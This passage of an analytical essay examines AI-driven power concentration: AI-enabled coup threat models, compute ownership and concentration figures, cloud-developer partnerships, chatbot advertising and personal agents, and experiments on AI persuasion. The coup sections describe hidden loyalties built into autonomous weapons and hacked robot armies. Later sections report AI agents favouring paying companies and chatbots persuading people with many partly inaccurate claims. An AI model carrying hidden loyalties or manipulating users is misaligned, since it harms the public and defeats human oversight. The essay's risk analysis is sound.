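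That difference matters for the coup argument because, while people still check the work, many of them know what the newest model can do, and some might object or talk to the press. AI has sped up the research but has not yet removed the people who could expose a plot. Outsiders may not notice when that changes, because the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

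A faster pace at Anthropic does not prove that it is pulling ahead of its rivals. If every leading company speeds up equally, the gap between them stays the same in months, but more progress happens in each month. At double speed, a four-month lead equals eight months of progress at the old rate. Davidson's scenario implies nine times the old speed, which would make the same lead equal to three years. Companies can also choose to slow down. Anthropic delayed training its next model in late November because of concerns about safety and self-improvement, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). A chief executive who wanted to seize power would presumably not do the same.

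### Losing power without a coup

A few people might also come to rule without overthrowing anybody. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a scenario in which the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties use AI systems run by technology companies to choose candidates, and the systems favour candidates who suit the companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer better handouts, and voters accept this because they are getting richer. A handful of owners decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe.

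Hadshar's explanation is mainly economic. Governments have selfish reasons to look after citizens who pay taxes and can strike. If AI did nearly all the work, governments would get their money from AI companies instead, much as some states now rely on oil. Hadshar estimates that oil provides about 90% of government revenue in Equatorial Guinea, which the ruling family runs as its private property, and about 70% in the Gulf states, where few people have a political voice. Norway gets about 30% from oil and is a healthy democracy. It may have stayed democratic because it had strong institutions before it found oil, which would be encouraging for other democracies. Or it may have done so because it still needed its taxpayers, in which case a state that relied on AI revenue might not stay democratic. These cases are too few to show which explanation is right. The United States still raises most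 of its federal revenue from taxes on people's incomes and wages.

Citizens might fail to resist because they no longer understand what is happening. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar imagines a US president in the 2030s who wants to block a merger between two AI companies. Together they would control 60% of the compute for the country's AI systems. A powerful government council, on which one of the companies holds three of nine seats, produces economic models that predict collapse if the president blocks the merger. People who ask their AI assistants hear much the same, because the assistants come from the two companies, and the president's proposal quietly fails.

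This resembles Zuboff's epistemic coup, except that the owners' power comes from replacing people's work, and they would keep it even if they held no personal data.

Democracies give votes and pensions to people who do no paid work, so economic usefulness cannot be the only source of political rights. Hadshar accepts this and expects governments to share out some of the wealth. But people who live on handouts cannot strike, and the values that now protect them might not last through a few generations in which nobody needs their work. Hadshar also says power might stay widely distributed, for example if the feedback in AI research fades or competition gives everyone access to very capable models.

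Hadshar and Davidson disagree about how central coups are. Hadshar puts more weight on wealth and confusion, and worries most about combinations, such as a company that becomes rich enough to buy political influence and then uses it to seize power. The gradual route needs no plot, but it requires AI to replace most human work, whereas a coup might require AI to replace only the people whose help the plotters lack.

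### Rivals, armies and the "myth" of AGI

Competitors usually catch up with the leading AI company, which makes exclusive access hard to keep, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge in their footnotes. In 2025 the compute needed to train a model to a given level was falling by a factor of three each year, so poorer groups could often match a leading model one to two years later. More than twenty groups had trained very expensive models since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades. Some developers also release open weights, which are a model's trained parameters, so that others can run and modify the model.

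By late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only months behind the best closed ones. Amazon released its first open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December, according to AI Forecast Ledger. Anthropic has also voluntarily given up exclusive access. In April 2026 it considered Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release, and offered it only to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

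A lag of a few months is reassuring only if little happens in that time. If progress doubles in speed, six months brings a year of progress at the old rate, and at nine times the old speed it brings four and a half years. People who download a model also do not get the chips to run millions of copies of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that AI companies use their own models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. Even if that guess is wrong, open weights can prevent a company from being the only one with a capable model, but not from having by far the largest AI workforce. Theft might also end a monopoly. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for an AI system able to replace top researchers, but that would do little to reassure most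 people who fear a coup.

Even a company with a huge AI workforce has no soldiers, and armies are slow to buy new technology. But Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that armies can move fast when they feel threatened, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb in four or five years. Their usual slowness makes Hadshar more worried, because an army with little practice in vetting AI might hold back for years and then rush to adopt it. A plotter also would not need to control the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Forces this small succeed when other soldiers stand aside, sometimes because they believe the coup has already won. Neither country was a mature democracy, so the examples are a poor guide to how American or British soldiers would behave.

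Nearly all the military routes in *AI-Enabled Coups* require an army that already uses autonomous weapons widely. A plotter could then take control of the weapons through the chain of command, through hidden loyalties built into them, or by hacking. The exception is a company or official that secretly manufactures its own robot force, which would require much better robots than anyone has. Hacking is the most advanced of the abilities these routes require, and OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" on the company's own scale. Such a model might help officers who were planning an ordinary coup, but it could not take over a robot army because none exists yet. The objection that these routes are impractical is therefore sound for now, but it will weaken as armies buy weapons that can fight without people.

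In *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute rejects the premise of this argument, treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a myth that serves the companies. The term usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person, but its definition is vague and keeps shifting. In AI Now's view, the promise of AGI attracts investment, distracts from present harms and makes regulation look like an obstacle to a momentous advance. Warnings that AGI could topple governments may simply be advertising for how powerful the product will be.

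Davidson and colleagues are open to this criticism. To show that very advanced AI might arrive within five or ten years, they cite in a footnote the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who benefit if investors believe them. The same footnote includes a survey of AI researchers whose median dates run from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition. The companies still had this incentive in 2026. Cotra reports that Anthropic stated in the document for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic also decided which parts of METR's evidence the public could see.

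But a claim can benefit a company and still be true. The coup argument requires only AI that can do the particular jobs for which plotters now need other people, not AGI that can do everything, and researchers can test those jobs one by one. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and its estimate of doubled progress makes it hard to dismiss AI research by AI as only a sales pitch, though Hong's results make it equally hard to believe that AI can already replace a company's staff. If the companies are right about what they are building, AI Now will have even more reason to worry about who owns the technology.

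## What AI developers' power rests on: data, compute and capital

Meredith Whittaker argues that the AI industry grew out of what Shoshana Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism. In June 2023 she called the AI boom part of the "surveillance derivative" business, Malay Mail reported. In her account, a few companies that had made money by collecting what people put on the internet were now using that data to build powerful predictive models. If she is right, critics of surveillance capitalism and critics of AI companies are criticising the same industry, and a law that limited data collection would also slow AI development. Whittaker sees promise in privacy laws partly because they could deprive AI models of data.

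The word "derivative" could mean several things. Advertising profits may have paid for the data centres, developers may have trained their models on records of people's behaviour, or AI products may be a new way of collecting such records. Each of these could be true without the others. For example, a developer could use borrowed money to train a model on library books and still use the model to spy on customers.

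### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI separately calculated that their share was 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad. For the 2025 estimates, Epoch AI measured compute by converting each chip into the number of H100s with the same peak speed.

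The table combines the company estimates in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) with a world total of about 20 million H100s from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Owner | Main source of revenue | Compute (millions of H100s) | Share of world total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Advertising | 5 | 25% | 625 |
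| Microsoft | Software and cloud services | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud services | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | Advertising | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | Software and cloud services | 1 | 5% | 25 |

The last column shows the square of each percentage, which gives large owners more weight. Economists call the sum of these squares the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is 10,000 if one company owns everything and close to zero if thousands of small companies share the market. These five companies contribute about 1,240. The other 29% of compute adds almost nothing if its owners are very small, and about 140 if they are as large as they can be without overtaking Oracle. The world index is therefore between 1,240 and 1,380, about the same as for seven or eight companies of equal size. This is below 1,800, the level above which the US merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market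 as highly concentrated.

By these figures, ownership is less concentrated than some critics believe. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), which defends Whittaker's and Zuboff's position, attributes to Whittaker the claim that four firms control 90% of compute. The four largest owners in the table have about two-thirds.

The result depends heavily on what one counts. Meta does not rent its chips to other developers, and if the other four companies were the only ones that did, the index for the rental market would be about 3,100. That figure is too high, because smaller firms such as CoreWeave also rent out chips and Google needs many of its chips itself. But a developer that wants a million H100s has far fewer possible suppliers than one that wants a hundred. All five companies are also American, and the US share alone would put an index by country above 5,000. That index may be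 more relevant for someone who worries more about a head of state's power than a chief executive's.

The index also doesn't measure size. Google's 5 million H100s are a twentieth of what Davidson and colleagues assumed the largest company might have in 2030. But the world's stock tripled in 2025. If that pace continued and Google kept its share, Google would have 100 million in under three years. Epoch doubts that such growth can last unless AI dramatically speeds up the economy, since spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

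### Advertising profits and borrowed money

Google and Meta own about half of the five companies' compute, or over a third of the world's. At both companies, AI and the surveillance business clearly developed together. They use many of their AI chips for advertising. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, both run AI systems that choose which posts and ads people see, and both attribute recent growth in their advertising business to advances in AI. Outside estimates suggest that choosing posts and ads took up about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025. Instagram's feed runs on a large transformer, the type of neural network also used in chatbots.

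Whittaker's claim fits less well with the companies that first funded OpenAI and Anthropic. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection regulator, draws on confidential company documents and lists the publicly reported investments. Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic. Google, the only one of the three that gets most of its revenue from advertising, had contributed about a tenth of the total. Amazon also sells a good deal of advertising, but most of its revenue comes from elsewhere.

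Profits of any kind now cover a smaller share of capital spending. The Next Web's *Alphabet and Amazon outpace Meta in AI* put the planned capital spending of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Google's parent company at more than $650 billion for 2026. The investor Tunguz (2026) cites a Bank of America forecast that the largest data-centre companies would issue $175 billion of debt that year, over six times their average for the previous five years. Microsoft was still funding its data centres from the cash its business generated, while Google and Amazon were borrowing. Advertising helped Google and Meta grow, but lenders are increasingly relying on what customers will pay for AI.

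### What the models learned from

Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which FTC staff convert to about 11 trillion words, or 112 million novels. Developers get text by copying web pages, buying licences and, if they own a platform, using what people post there. A Washington Post investigation of the data behind tools like ChatGPT found Wikipedia entries, patent databases and forums for World of Warcraft players.

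People wrote most of this for others to read. Behavioural surplus, in Zuboff's sense, would instead be the record of who visited the forum, how long they stayed and what they bought afterwards. Such a record helps predict clicks, but would probably teach a model little about medicine or programming. The second version of Whittaker's claim is therefore weak if "surveillance" means tracking people, but much stronger if it includes taking their published work without asking.

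Owning a platform does give some developers an advantage. Cloud companies hold text that others cannot copy from the web, such as private messages and what people type into forms, and FTC staff found at least one AI developer that sought, or planned to seek, training data from its cloud partner's products. Google's search engine gives it another advantage. A Brookings contributor who co-wrote a report on the market for licensed text argues that publishers cannot keep their pages out of Google's AI without becoming harder to find in its search results. That advantage fits Doctorow's argument better than Zuboff's, because it comes from dominating search and would exist even if Google kept no files on its users.

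Conversations with chatbots are closer to behavioural surplus. OpenAI trains its models on the chats of consumers who have not opted out, and Anthropic adopted a similar policy in 2025. Both exempt business customers by default. A chat can show where a model misunderstood a question or gave an answer the user had to correct. Developers otherwise pay contractors to rank a model's answers, which takes a lot of labour. A popular chatbot can therefore help its owner improve the next one, but the companies do not disclose how much of their progress comes from users' chats.

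Models can also learn from other models. Training on AI-written text may make a model worse, but carefully chosen answers from a stronger model can be good training data. FTC staff found that one cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. The AI Now Institute notes a widespread belief that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its cheap 2025 model partly on answers from an OpenAI model. In programming and mathematics, a model can learn from its own attempts. Developers need less data about people when these methods work well.

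### What is scarce now

Compute is the clearest bottleneck. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre belonging to its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX. One cloud company told the FTC that the quality of AI systems was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources". In late 2023 some developers waited months for chips from the major cloud companies, and smaller developers that could not sign long contracts sometimes got none.

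Developers have already used much of the text freely available on the web, so new, high-quality human writing has become more valuable. They can partly make up for the shortage of public text with licensed, private or machine-generated text, but they have few alternatives when chips are scarce.

Very few people know how to train the largest models. One company told the FTC that there were "only a few groups in the world who understand the methodology". Large companies have sometimes hired a start-up's leaders without buying the start-up outright. Inflection's former chief executive became head of Microsoft's AI division, and Character.ai's former head became one of three leaders of work on Google's main model. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers very high pay to join Meta.

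AI developers need capital to buy chips and hire researchers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and predicted costs of $5–10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Even with enough money, developers can't get chips quickly when everyone wants the same ones. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a cycle in which more compute makes better models, which attract customers whose payments fund more compute. A company can enter this cycle without an advertising business, as Anthropic did, but it first needs access to someone else's machines.

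### Renting from a rival

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100s, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind used 1.6 million and Anthropic used 1.2 million. OpenAI may thus have used more compute than DeepMind, even though Google owned almost three times as much as OpenAI used. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's true figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million.

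The companies that rent out computing power also build their own AI models. AI Now argues that these companies control the supply if compute stays scarce and can sell more AI at lower cost if models become cheaper to run, so they benefit either way. Its main example is Microsoft's early partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI got computing at a fraction of the usual price, while Microsoft got a promise of billions of dollars in cloud spending and a share of OpenAI's future revenue (20% as of early 2025).

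A cloud company invests in an AI developer, which then spends much of the money on the investor's cloud. FTC staff call this circular spending. Anthropic, for example, had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud, not counting any commitment tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion investment. The investor takes less risk than the size of its investment suggests. One cloud company noted that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the machines to someone else or use them itself.

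Besides income, the partnerships gave at least one of the investing cloud companies weekly figures on its partner's revenue, and gave more than one of them rights to some of their partners' core technology. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before putting it on its partner's cloud. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Advocates of structural separation want to end this conflict of interest by barring companies from owning both the cloud and the models.

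FTC staff did not decide whether the deals harmed competition, and the confidential documents they used date only up to September 2024. Lina Khan, then the FTC chair, went further and said such partnerships could create market lock-in and deprive start-ups of what they need. In their report, the staff identified exclusivity terms and technical barriers as possible causes of lock-in.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since gained more freedom to choose their suppliers. OpenAI now rents compute from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, and Anthropic also uses several suppliers. AI Now describes a shift from exclusive partnerships to mutual dependence. Epoch estimates that the two developers together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their compute kept quadrupling each year while the world's supply tripled each year, they would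 use about 80% within five years. The cloud companies would then be at least as dependent on the two developers as the developers were on them.

Relying on a cloud company's machines may place a limited check on a developer's chief executive who wants to run a vast, secret AI workforce. The executive would need access to those machines, and would find it harder to keep exclusive access to the developer's technology if the cloud company had rights to it. However, a cloud company cannot easily tell what its customer's models are doing. Google does not face this check, since it has its own chips, models and data centres.

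### What customers pay for

El Louadi argues that the high valuations of AI companies reflect the expected value of exclusive access to the behavioural data of billions of people. The main example is OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion while it was losing $13.5 billion a year. El Louadi cites Zuboff and Whittaker for this view, but does not break down the income investors expected.

Anthropic, however, built its business without advertising. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. According to Epoch, demand for the most capable models was growing especially fast for coding and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. Customers who use models for these tasks are paying for work rather than for predictions about people.

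OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions, business customers and developers who build on its models. Its advertising has grown quickly since the summer. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, said that ads were earning money at an annualized rate of $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Holiday shopping probably inflated that rate. Even $3 billion would pay for only 6% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026.

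El Louadi was still partly right about where OpenAI was heading. The first ads in ChatGPT appeared three months after the paper's publication in November 2025. Valuations reflect expected future income, and some investors may have expected advertising to become far larger than it is now. But Anthropic grew by selling software work to businesses, which should have been difficult if access to people's data explained the value of AI companies in general.

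### Conversations, ads and personal agents

The third version of Whittaker's claim has become stronger as chatbots have gained ads and memory. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT for new kitchen ideas, then mentions his budget, and then says a baby is due in March. A search engine might receive only the first question. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that OpenAI's advertising software infers what a user wants from several turns of a conversation before running an auction.

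EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the software chooses ads. It turns the chat into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the chat's meaning, and searches for ads with similar numbers. A language model trained for the purpose also reads the chat and suggests ads. This happens separately from the system that writes the answer, so a fault in the advertising software does not delay the reply. The separation may help keep advertisers from influencing the answers, but the advertising software still reads what the user wrote.

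Before OpenAI introduced ads, Microsoft put them in its chatbot in 2023 and Google added them to its AI search summaries in 2024. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its AI assistant to choose ads and posts on Facebook and Instagram from that December, though not at first in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. In the United States, the limits on such practices come largely from the companies' own policies. FTC staff warned in 2024 that a company could be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly changed its terms to use people's data for AI, but this warning applies less to a company that announces the change openly.

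Personal agents, which are assistants that do things like shopping or booking appointments for people, could collect far more data. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released one for the general public since mid-2026. Colville writes for the Open Markets Institute, a research group that campaigns against monopolies, and expects these companies to aim for a single assistant through which people do nearly everything online.

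The sleepless woman who once typed her symptoms into a search engine could ask such an agent to deal with the problem. It might check her calendar and the heart rate from her watch, order sleeping tablets and book a doctor. The company that owns the agent would not need to predict which tablets she would choose, because the agent would choose them. Researchers have run separate experiments on whether chatbots can also talk people into things they do not want.

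Colville warns that a dominant AI agent could charge shops high commissions, favour companies that pay, and raise prices for people whose data shows they will pay more. It could also shape what political news its users see. If people relied on it to reach essential services, its owner could threaten to cut off their access. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* summarises an earlier Open Markets report, which argues that governments should either require agents to serve their users or make sure people know when an agent is working for a company.

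The two accounts overlap most on personal agents. Unlike a coding model, a personal agent needs information about someone's life to be much help. If it is also very capable, people will trust it with more tasks and so tell it more. The coercion Colville fears requires only an agent that millions of people would find hard to give up, not AI that can replace soldiers.

Competition may prevent this. The think tank ICLE cites frequent new models and a continuing race for the lead as signs of intense rivalry among AI assistants. Six companies launched agents within a few months, which supports that view. But the French competition authority, in an advisory opinion reported by PPC Land, describes how a market of competing chatbots can become more like a gateway. Colville adds that the largest companies start with an advantage. By Colville's count, Google can connect its assistant to 29 of its own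 products, including Gmail, Maps and Android, and Microsoft can connect its assistant to 18. A new company with a better agent might still struggle to get access to the emails and calendars that would make it useful.

Marciniak considers private power over people's rights most dangerous when four conditions coincide: people need a service to take part in economic or social life, they cannot easily replace the provider, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. Personal agents do not yet meet the first condition, since almost everyone can still book a doctor's appointment without one. They may meet the second sooner. Someone who switches agents after a few months loses a little convenience, but after ten years the old agent may hold details of their life that they have forgotten.

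## How far personal data lets a company change what people do

An assistant that has worked for someone for ten years might be very good at persuading them. Zuboff's theory depends on companies having some ability to influence behaviour, because that is part of what their customers pay for. In the safety camp's view, persuasion is only one tool for gaining political control, and a plotter with a robot army could do without it. Since 2010, researchers have been measuring how far companies can influence people, first on Facebook and more recently with chatbots.

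### Votes, moods and news feeds

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment run with Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million adult users saw a reminder to vote at the top of their news feed, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder. The researchers then checked public voting records for 6.3 million users.

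People who saw a reminder to vote that showed their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no reminder. The reminder without faces had no measurable effect, so the increase depended on Facebook knowing who people's friends were. That information is personal data, but it is hardly behavioural surplus in Zuboff's sense, since a social network cannot work without it.

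Bond and colleagues estimate that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 indirectly, through close friends. The larger number is less certain, because the effect on each close friend was only slightly larger than the effects that arose by chance in the researchers' simulations. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and again found that the message increased voting, although campaigns were already sending people many reminders (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017).

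An effect of 0.39 percentage points means the message changed the behavior of about one person in 256. If it worked equally well on all 60 million people, it would bring out 234,000 extra voters. The estimate of 60,000 is lower because the researchers counted only users they could match to voting records. For comparison, George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

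But a reminder to vote that goes to everyone brings out both candidates' supporters. To help one candidate, a company would have to predict how people will vote and use that to choose who sees the reminder. If it showed the reminder to one million people in a closely divided state, and the reminder worked as well as in 2010, 3,900 more people would vote. The candidate's gain would depend on how accurately the company had predicted their votes.

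| Share of recipients who favour the candidate | Extra votes for the candidate | Extra votes for the opponent | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,950 | 1,950 | 0 |
| 60% | 2,340 | 1,560 | 780 |
| 90% | 3,510 | 390 | 3,120 |

These numbers are rough, since the experiment's results are consistent with a true effect of anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points. The net gain in the last row could therefore be as low as 500 or as high as 5,800. Facebook did not target people this way in 2010, when it assigned them to the groups at random. But the example shows how personal data could matter a great deal even if it doesn't make a message more convincing. The company would only need a good guess about which party people prefer, not an understanding of their fears. This is close to Doctorow's view that targeting mostly finds people who are already willing.

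Changing how people feel seems to be harder. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, hid some emotional posts in the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for a week. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. That is about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ. The study also counted words rather than measuring moods, and someone may write a little less cheerfully without feeling worse.

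The experiment caused far more alarm than its results justified, largely because the users did not know they were in it. Verma wrote for the journal, in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, that Facebook may not have followed the usual principles of informed consent, though as a private company it had no obligation to. A company that can run such an experiment in secret can also learn what influences people, which may be more useful to it than this one small effect.

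Facebook's feed also seems to have less influence on political opinions than many critics assumed. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes one of the experiments around the 2020 US election, in which researchers cut what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The cut had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes. Even leaving Facebook altogether changes people only slightly. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* pools the results of an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election with those of earlier studies and finds that people who deactivate their accounts gain about a twentieth of a standard deviation in well-being.

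These results are evidence against the idea that a feed can transform people's political views within a few months. They are weaker evidence about deliberate campaigns, because the 2020 experiment changed the mix of sources without trying to persuade anyone. It also left everyone else's feed unchanged, so it could not detect changes that spread through a whole society. And an advertiser can profit even if it influences only a few people in a hundred.

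### Does it help a chatbot to know who you are?

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people take part in short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against another person or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

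When GPT-4 had these six facts, the odds that participants would move towards its side were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Odds of 1.812 to 1 mean that GPT-4 was more persuasive in about 64% of the cases where the two differed. Human opponents who had the same facts did no better than those without them.

The study was too small to separate the effect of the personal data from that of the model. The original paper reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them, but the *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, which raised the probability of getting such a large difference by chance from 4% to 7%, above the usual 5% threshold. The best estimate is still that the facts raised the odds by 48.7%, but the plausible range runs from a slight reduction to more than a doubling.

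*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model set up to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Some models were given the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it. Some had also been trained on nine further facts, such as age and party, or used those facts to choose their replies.

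This personal information added 0.43 points, and no way of using it added more than one point. The table compares that effect with the effects of other changes the researchers tested.

| What changed | Added shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| The model had personal information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Developers used ten times as much compute to train the model | 1.59 |
| The prompt told the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
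| Software picked the most persuasive of several possible replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced an older one | 3.50 |

The rows come from separate comparisons, so they cannot be added together. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, of which personal information would account for about a twentieth. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size and differed in the further training OpenAI had given them. A developer can therefore make a model much more persuasive through training that outsiders cannot inspect, perhaps without intending to.

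Hackenburg and colleagues trained the software that picked replies on a different kind of data, 56,283 earlier conversations, so that it could predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would be most persuasive. With its help, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. This makes it hard to control persuasion by limiting compute, although the software that picked the replies was itself a version of GPT-4o.

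A company with hundreds of millions of users has far more conversations to learn from than the 56,000 the researchers paid volunteers for. It could use them to find out what persuades people in general, then persuade someone it knows nothing about. A strict limit on collecting data might slow this down, but a company could also pay volunteers, as the researchers did.

### Quantity of argument

Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

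A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters then studied and practised against the AI that had beaten them, but they still lost.

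The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, which cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. People's sense that the other side had made things up had almost nothing to do with how many of its claims were inaccurate. The debaters and the AI models were talking to strangers, so the AI did not win by knowing its listeners well.

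AI can also get people to act. In the same study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI by 21.3 pence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions, using their own names and email addresses. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

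The petition experiments are also a reason not to rely too much on the table above, which covers only opinions. The approaches that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Emphasising facts about the issue worked well on opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Personal data might therefore affect actions more or less than the 0.43 points suggest. The AI got most of its extra signatures from people who already supported the cause. As with the voting reminder, a company that knew who those people were could avoid many wasted conversations.

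Some recent experiments find a larger effect of tailoring. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants ranked a set of options and then talked to an AI that used several established persuasion techniques. When the AI tailored its arguments to the person's context, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not and 26.7% when it used no personalisation of any kind. Participants did not trust the tailored AI more, but they did feel that it had influenced them.

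Other results are mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. Wrongly personalised appeals did worse than generic ones in both studies, so a company with bad data might be better off not using it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which political messages that GPT-4 tailored to as many as nine personal attributes did no better than a well-written generic message.

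Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers count as personal data. A model can infer little about which argument will persuade a man from the fact that he is 34 and votes Labour. If it also has the fact that his baby is due in March, it can point out that his kitchen has to be finished by February. Most experiments have used data like age and party, but people tell chatbots a good deal about their plans and circumstances.

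### Memory and attachment

Google DeepMind researchers tested whether people feel closer to a chatbot that has personal information about them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), they had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots remembered the previous days' conversations, some had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and some had no information about the person. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, and neither memory nor a profile increased this effect.

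At the end of the study, the researchers asked participants for unusual uses of a household object and let the AI make suggestions. Participants whose chatbot had a memory were no more likely than the others to accept impossible suggestions, but accepted slightly more of the plausible ones. The number of personal details those participants revealed also rose faster from day to day. Both findings come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of comparisons, so they may be due to chance. If the faster rise in disclosure is real, memory helps a company collect more personal details. Google has an interest in the outcome because it sells an assistant with a memory, but it published these findings along with the reassuring ones.

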